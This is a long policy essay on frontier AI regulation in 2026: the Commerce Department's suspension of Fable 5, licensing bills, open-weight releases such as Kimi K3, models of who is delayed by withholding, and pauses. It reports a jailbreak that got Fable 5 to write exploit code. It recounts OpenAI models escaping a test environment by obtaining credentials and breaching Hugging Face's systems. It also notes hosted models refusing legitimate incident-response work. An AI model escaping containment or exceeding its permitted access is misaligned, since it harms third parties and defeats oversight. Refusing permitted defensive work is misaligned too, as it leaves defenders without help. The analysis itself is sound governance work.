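The government had begun with a milder measure, an executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a framework under which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the government could examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with trusted partners. Public release usually comes after partners get access, so the full delay could be longer.

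An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it began, after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. The loudest complaint was that review would slow American developers in the race with China. Another was that a voluntary system could "harden into a de facto licensing regime". Others wanted a licensing regime. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, another law and policy publication.

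On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. A week earlier, the company had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities.

The Commerce Department's order came three days later. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because it could not check nationality in real time, it cut off everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the department sent the letter. A law-firm note on Mondaq describes the order as the first known American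 use of export-control powers on a particular frontier model.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

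If that is right, the order withheld no capability relevant to those flaws, because substitutes already existed. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing this, but others can repeat the test. A better defence of the order is that the report was a warning. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and at the time no open-weight model matched the capabilities that Fable's safeguards blocked. If researchers could get past the safeguards for a harmless task within days, an attacker might get past them for a dangerous one. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address that risk. Its statement that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, is more relevant.

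The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Both models were available again on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

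### Licensing in practice, and in Congress

Before Anthropic's models were back, the government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned a broad release but instead started with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but wrote that it should not become the "long-term default".

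In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. That seems fair, because a developer who declines to take part knows that the government has already taken one company's best models off the market and is also a large customer.

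Many critics of the system do not object to licensing itself. In June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release, without agreed thresholds or formal tests. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks that the business publication PYMNTS reprinted. Anthropic itself wants a law with clear rules that lets the government block unsafe releases. It has also proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A technique scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing, so a government that used this scale would tolerate more jailbreaks as capabilities spread.

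Congress is considering several ways to put such powers into law, but none has been enacted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block models and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the leading proposals as of December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive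 of the three.

### Why licensing needs a middle speed

Suppose the US government holds back an American company's dangerous model for 30 days. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent after 10 days, the licence keeps the capability from the public for only those 10 days. For the other 20, it only keeps the American company out of the market. If the foreign equivalent takes four months to arrive, the licence keeps the capability from the public for all 30 days. A one-year hold would work for its full length only if the foreign equivalent took at least a year. Whether capabilities spread too fast for licensing to work therefore depends on how long the licence delays a release.

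Now suppose that nobody else could match the model for ten years, and that its developer sold access over the internet without publishing the parameters. The government would have less reason to require permission in advance. It could let the model go on sale, watch what people did with it and order it off the market if something went wrong. The June order took two models offline within about a day. The case for acting before release is strongest when a mistake is hard to reverse, as it is once others have the capability too. Some harms would happen too quickly for a recall to help, but slow spread makes most mistakes easier to correct.

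By this standard a 30-day review is short enough, and so are the 90 days in the earlier draft. Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months, and a longer one for cyber capabilities. Legislation is much slower. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models stay four months behind, by then anyone will have been able to download the equivalent of today's best models for more than a year. A licensing law passed in 2026 or 2027 could affect later, more capable models, but it would come too late for models like Mythos.

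The lag might also get longer if governments withheld models more often, because followers who train on a leader's outputs cannot start until they have access to them. A follower that relies on its own research would hardly be delayed. But a short hold is useful only if somebody uses the time, for instance to repair software, and Anthropic expects that defending the world's software "might take years".

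### Accidents inside the developer

Some reasons for licensing have little to do with the spread of capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues worried about accidents as well as misuse, including models that evade human control. Howard thought this didn't justify licensing development, because models "cannot cause harm without being used". That is strictly true, but developers use their models before they release them.

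In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company had reduced the models' safeguards and put the models in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski dislike the common claim that the models had "gone rogue", because the models had been told to find routes through computer systems and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how developers deploy and contain their models, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release.

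A rule that made OpenAI isolate its tests properly would have prevented this accident whether its closest rival was one month or ten years behind. A release licence would not have prevented it, because the harm came from a test. The leading developer is the first to test each new capability, so rules on testing are useful even when only one country adopts them. This is the main exception to the need for a middle speed of spread.

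The exception is weaker for the worst accidents. If a model that escaped its developer's control could do damage everywhere, its country of origin would not matter much. Careful American testing would protect people only until an unlicensed developer elsewhere ran the same risk, so the speed of spread would matter again. Even then, a few months of testing could produce methods that developers elsewhere might copy.

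### How much do safety rules slow a leader down?

Many opponents of licensing accept that it might reduce some risks but think it would hand the lead to China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop models and sell them abroad. Scott Alexander tried to estimate this effect in 2025, before any of the restrictions, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

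He assumed that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. He then considered the main safety bills of the time, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which called for the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic capabilities and report the results. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training GPT-6 might cost $25–75 billion, which would make the tests about a thousandth of the total.

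People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would be in "complexity, personnel, and delay", and suggested a figure ten times higher, 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the rules he expected activists to ask for next, which were external audits of safety and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce the American advantage in compute from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

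If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, as in the formula in the section on chip controls, a drop in the ratio from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by about 0.9%, or three to six days for a lead of one to two years. Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. If they doubled the cost of training, the ratio would fall to 5 and the United States would lose about 30% of its lead, or roughly four to seven months. He agrees that costs on that scale could tip a close race, but points out that selling China advanced chips would reduce the US advantage far more.

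The best objection is that a review imposes a fixed delay, not a percentage increase in training costs. If a government holds a finished model for 30 days, its developer loses 30 days in the market, however many chips it has. That is five to ten times the delay Alexander estimated. The problem gets worse if the lead is shorter than he thought. With a four-month lead, losing 1% of compute sets the developer back about a day, but a 30-day review uses up a quarter of the lead.

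This objection doesn't apply to the bills that Alexander was discussing, because none of them required permission to release a model. A review also doesn't stop research, because the developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one. A 30-day review of every model therefore delays each release by 30 days, but the delays don't add up. Some of the waiting would happen anyway. Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. A short review therefore probably sets a developer back by much less than 30 days in the race to build the most capable model.

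Holding back models may do more harm in the race to use AI, which Alexander thinks China is most likely to win. He argues that safety rules barely affect this race because schools and hospitals would not have to do anything. That was true of the bills he examined, but the restrictions of June 2026 kept finished models from businesses that wanted to use them. OpenAI objected to the restrictions on its models partly because they kept its best tools from users and cyber defenders.

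Alexander also argues that modest rules could help the leader. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would slow anyone trying to steal them. He expected small rules to make larger ones less likely, because unprepared governments overreact when something goes wrong. Khan gives a similar account of June 2026, when officials had done "no preparatory work" because they had dismissed the risks. Alexander expected external safety audits to be among the next rules, and according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

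### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no say in these restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others. In June, businesses and governments in countries allied to the United States lost access to Anthropic's best models without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Some American organisations then regained access to Mythos 5 before Anthropic's foreign partners did.

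Eighteen days without a new model did little harm by itself, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as a future one. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. But if defending power grids and hospitals comes to require frontier models, a country that depends on foreign models will have a weakness that another government can exploit or create by accident. Countries without access to a restricted model still get some of the benefits, since the repairs to flaws that Mythos Preview found in Linux and OpenBSD protected users everywhere. Software used only by one country's hospitals or ministries would not get the same attention unless its maintainers had access.

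Most countries cannot realistically build their own frontier model. The cost of training the leading models has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of cheaper measures. Governments could negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, share resources with their neighbours, train and keep skilled people, fix the basic security problems that attackers use most, and keep open-weight models in reserve.

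That last option depends on how quickly capabilities spread. If open-weight models stay a few months behind, a country that loses access to an American model can switch to something slightly older. The country loses little, Washington has little leverage, and Chinese developers gain a customer. If open-weight models fall years behind, losing access is much more serious, and American officials can ask for more in return for it. Kimi K3's test results in July 2026 put it somewhere between these two cases. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that the open-weight option is more politically exposed than people assume.

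## Open weights: whom does withholding a model delay?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had kept the weights and could stop the service. No government can do that with a model anyone can download, because the copies keep working whatever the developer or a court decides. Someone therefore has to judge whether a model is safe before it is published, and that judgement depends partly on a guess about how soon someone else would publish a similar one.

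### The case for keeping weights private

Developers often learn what a model can do only after many people have used it. A company that finds out after six months that its hosted model is helping people make weapons can add a filter, ban accounts or withdraw the model. If it had published the weights, it could do none of these things. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many technology companies, supports open release but accepts that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

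Safeguards are also weaker once a model's weights are public. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can filter its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of open release, grants that this is sometimes possible "with trivial ease".

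A published model can become more dangerous over time as people find better ways to prompt it, train it on specialised data and connect it to new tools. A test before release shows only what the model can do with the methods available at the time. Developers can anticipate some later uses, but they can't test with methods that haven't been invented. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested versions retrained as an attacker might retrain them.

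Finally, attackers may be able to use a new capability faster than defenders can. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei worries that people could use capable models to turn viruses into weapons quickly, with widely available materials. He thinks defending against such viruses would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving both sides the same model on the same day gives attackers an advantage.

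### The case for publishing them

The most influential reply, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), argues that release decisions should depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by closed models, other open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. An open model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little risk if dozens of other programs write them just as well.

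OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss.

Supporters also expect benefits. Nvidia's letter argues that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards. Businesses can adapt it and keep their data to themselves, and competition lowers prices. If most people rely on a few closed models, a failure or break-in at one provider affects many of them. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

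The letter says that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this some support. Commey recounts that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. Hosted frontier models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the work on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. As alternatives to publishing weights, Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode to known incident responders, or that responders could hold a vetted model privately.

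AI Frontiers also argues that restrictions need strong evidence of harm, and that even the best models as of August 2025 gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over seven months later, so the same standard of evidence now gives more support to caution, at least about cyberattacks. The essay would also accept compulsory outside testing before release if necessary. Amodei wants safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so the two positions are closer in practice than the talk of feudalism and pandemics suggests.

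### Why both cases need a date

Suppose an American company is about to publish the weights of a model that nobody else can match. If a foreign developer will publish an equivalent next month anyway, the American release gives attackers only one extra month. The release can't be undone, but after that month, recalling the weights would be nearly useless even if it were possible. If no equivalent will appear for five years, almost all of the model's risk is marginal, and the marginal-risk argument favors keeping the weights private.

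Existing substitutes reduce the added benefit of a release as well as the added risk. If a similar Chinese model is already online, an American one adds little to anyone's ability to find and repair software flaws. It mainly gives people a choice of supplier, which is why Hedlin wants safer American models among the options. Someone who argues that a release is harmless because substitutes exist can't also credit it with the model's full defensive value.

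Judging releases one at a time can also miss how risk accumulates. If every developer publishes because another has published something nearly as good, each release adds little risk, but the total may grow a great deal. The first developer to publish at a new level of capability, as Moonshot was in July 2026, cannot justify its release by pointing to an open substitute.

### Commey's model of who gets delayed

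"The time to a substitute" is also too simple, because different groups find substitutes at different speeds. Commey builds a mathematical model around this. A developer has a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it has four options:

- offer the model only through a hosted service;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish it at once with safeguards;
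- publish it at once with minimal restrictions.

Withholding a model affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a model released abroad. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, often lack these routes. Opportunistic attackers would misuse the model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble to get it.

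While the developer withholds the model, each of the first two groups finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey gives each group a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model gives it to everyone immediately. The expected capability that a group has gained from release by time t, compared with withholding, is therefore

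q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the full capability is to that group. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year they give these results:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share of the full uplift that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 50% |
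| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | no substitute | about 0% | nearly 100% |

The first two rows illustrate what Commey calls access inversion, in which withholding a capability to keep it from attackers gives them an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. He measures the advantage by the total time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. At the baseline rates, sophisticated attackers keep 73% of the weighted time they would have had if the developer had published at once, and defenders keep 67%. The result reverses if defenders are faster. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82% of the full uplift for attackers after a year and 22% for defenders.

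Who gains more depends on how useful the model is to each side, as well as on speed. Commey's baseline sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. The gains from release after one year are then nearly equal, at 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. If Amodei is right about biology, the attackers' figure would be far higher in that field.

Opportunistic attackers change the ranking of the four options. They have the fewest alternatives, so withholding delays them most. Compared with minimally restricted weights, a hosted service prevents 96% of their misuse in the baseline. Safeguards on published weights still prevent 62%, because many casual users won't bother to remove them. Commey also applies a one-time penalty to open release because it is irreversible.

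With all of this included, the best option at baseline is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later with safeguards. This narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards, even though sophisticated attackers in the baseline find substitutes faster than defenders do. A permanently hosted service is well behind, and minimally restricted release is last. The best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

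He then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and each of the four options was best in some of them. A hosted service was best in 25% of combinations when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes relative to defenders, and in 13% when they were fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference, with the hosted service's share rising from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of misuse to 38% in the highest. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Narrower ranges reduced the hosted service's overall share from 18% to 8%, and wider ones raised it to 32%.

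The model also shows what a head start for defenders can achieve. The head start works if they deploy a fix before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey assumes that defenders take 4.8 months on average. A 30-day head start, the length of the government's review in the section on licensing, would then succeed 18% of the time. A four-month one would succeed about half the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only 72% of the time.

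All these figures rest on inputs that Commey calls "illustrative assumptions". He lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute;
- how long defenders need, and what it costs them;
- how long it takes to get from having a model to having working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
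- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders involved, and whether a given capability is cheaper to use for attack or defence;
- how often hosted services refuse legitimate defensive work.

Release dates can't fill these gaps, because the time between two releases doesn't measure how long a particular group needs to obtain and use the second model.

Commey's model is also limited by treating the groups' searches as independent. When a foreign developer publishes weights, everyone can get them on the same day. If such a release takes four months on average (a rate of 3 a year) and the other routes stay as Commey models them, then after a year, publishing the original AI model would have added only about 2% of the full uplift for sophisticated attackers, 2.5% for defenders and 5% for opportunistic attackers. Withholding it would have delayed the uplift somewhat in the first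 few months but made almost no difference by the end of the year. By then it would also matter little which group had been faster. The nearly 100% in the table is realistic only if nobody else publishes.

### What Moonshot released

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and sold access to it from the start. It published the weights eleven days later, along with tools for running the model efficiently. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, calls it the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips, so most people can't run it at home even though they can download it. They have to rent the hardware or find a company that hosts the model.

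The timing suited Moonshot because it was running out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days as a result. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model from their data centres. Chan thinks the chip shortage caused by export controls makes this strategy more attractive to Chinese developers, though it is not their only reason for using it.

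### Weeks, months or copying?

*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the previous gap of six to eight months had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was "gone" because K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago".

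That phrase measures from when those models stopped being the best, so it gives a smaller number than the calendar lag. *On Kimi K3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article on the release, suggested three to five months. Axios also contrasted K3 with Amodei's statement in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). But a strong general score does not refute an estimate about cyberattacks, where K3 did much worse than the best closed models.

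David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, treated K3 as evidence that the rest of the world was catching up fast. He complained that the United States was "tying itself in knots", partly because of the push for officials to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's proposal, five weeks earlier, to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. In Sacks' view, such rules would hold back American developers but not Chinese ones.

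Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, treated K3 as evidence of copying and evasion, claiming that Moonshot had distilled Fable and gained access to banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Because of the June withdrawal, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. That left little time for distillation from Fable to account for much of K3's ability, although Moonshot could also have learned from older American models. *On Kimi K3* describes the model as "somewhat distilled".

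If Sacks is right, Chinese developers will produce the next substitute whatever the US government does, so an American company would gain little by withholding a model. If Kratsios is right, tighter controls on chips and distillation could delay it, and withholding a model would gain more time. Their dispute doesn't affect whether people can download K3.

### Ban or no ban

On 20 July, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described a renewed effort to restrict these models on cybersecurity grounds and noted that a ban on downloadable files would be hard to enforce. Two days later, 179 American start-ups signed a letter against a ban. The letter said that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models and that many would fail without them, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施*,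 2026).

Nvidia's letter, which does not mention China, followed on 24 July. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It defends distillation as a common technique but accepts that unlawfully extracting value from closed models is a legitimate concern. The number of signatories grew from 25 to 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising, because its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had just written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

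Anthropic did not sign the letter, but it did not want a ban on open models either. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and preferred to act on chips, distillation and safety testing.

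Forlini doubts that much of this is a matter of principle. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and software firms save money by using those models. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that closed developers have valuations to protect, and that academics like himself need open models for their research. He also asks who will pay to train open models. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they depend on the spending of the closed companies whose prices they undercut. Open models might then keep up only as long as those companies can afford to train leading models.

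A ban makes little sense as a defence against cyberattacks. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a reposted commentary, points out that everyone outside the United States could still use the models. Criminals inside the country could ignore the ban, while hospitals and security firms would have to obey it. In Commey's terms, a ban would lower the rate at which defenders find substitutes and leave the attackers' rate almost unchanged.

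The better arguments for a ban are about suppliers. Some officials and members of Congress fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that an open-weight model's data and development history can remain unknown, and that users might not know whether it sends their data elsewhere. These concerns would be just as serious if Chinese models were years behind, as long as American companies still used them.

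Washington did not ban the models. It had already shown its reluctance in June, when *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July officials also considered milder measures, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

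Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals in Congress to limit government use of Chinese models, neither of which was law as of mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by Moonshot, DeepSeek and others, including versions that American companies have modified.

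By late November the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make US companies say publicly when they use Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says it was unclear whether the idea had much support and that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, were all Chinese.

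## Pauses: how long can a leader stop before a rival catches up?

A pause stops developers from training better models, usually to give safety research time to catch up, while licences and closed weights limit the spread of models that developers have already trained. Anyone who pauses gives rivals a chance to close the gap, so the useful length of a pause depends on who takes part. A company that pauses alone can lose its lead to domestic competitors, a country can lose its lead to foreign ones, and the parties to a treaty have to worry that one of them will cheat.

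### One company stops

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic hoped the policy would force it to take safeguards seriously and that other companies would copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

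Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

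The announcement (Anthropic, 2026) also gives reasons unrelated to competitors. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, but that was not enough to show that they were dangerous. A company acting alone might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to stop indefinitely if it could not build a required safeguard, even with a ten-year lead.

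A weaker promise to pause remains in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", a term the policy does not define. It may rarely apply for long, since OpenAI needed only 80 days to announce a model competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of cyber capabilities. The July 2026 version of the policy also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not commit it to pausing.

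The collective action argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones. Suppose Anthropic leads its nearest competitor by three months and pauses for six. The frontier stands still for about three months, until the competitor catches up and starts to advance it. If Anthropic pauses for only two months, it delays the frontier by two months and keeps a small lead.

Some objections to companies making this choice apply no matter how far behind their competitors are. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that democratic governments, not any single company, decide the pace of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

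### One country stops

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed ways for the United States to start alone:

- Make companies spend all their compute on serving customers, which leaves none for training.
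- Reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- Let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- Have outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and set a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group gives several reasons why a US pause could be worthwhile even if China didn't join. Chinese developers would have less to distil or steal. American companies could use the time to improve their security, which might give them a larger lead later. China might also choose to slow down for its own safety. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. The group puts that lead at 4–8 months but estimates that China would take "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted.

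Opponents doubt that the United States can safely pause. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects even to Amodei's milder plan. Bauschard, who criticises the idea of an AI race, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he still rejects a full stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

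### Why a six-month lag is not a six-month deadline

If a follower learns from the leader, it slows down as it gets closer, so a country six months behind would need more than six months to catch up with a leader that paused. A common argument against a national pause is that China is six months behind, so a six-month pause would give away the whole lead. This confuses the current lag with the time needed to catch up.

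Gan derives how much longer such a follower needs to catch up. Let *G* be the capability gap and *G₀* its size when the leader stops. The follower gains *a* points a month through its own research, and diffusion from the leader closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. In total, the follower gains *a* + *δG* points a month.

1. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

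   dG/dt = −(a + δG)

2. The solution is

   G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

3. The follower catches up when G(t) = 0. Let u = δG₀/a, which compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The catch-up time is then

   T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

4. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing T* by this lag gives

   T*/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

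The ratio is 1 if the follower borrows nothing, and it rises with u. A fraction u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the ratio is 2. That requires u to be about 3.9, which means that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Follower B in the opening section was almost exactly this case. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the other lags in the AI Futures Project's range imply very different followers:

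| Calendar lag | Catch-up time ÷ lag | u | Share of progress from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

These shares are how much Chinese developers would have to borrow for the AI Futures Project's 12-month judgement to be right, not measurements of how much they do borrow. The project gave that judgement without a calculation.

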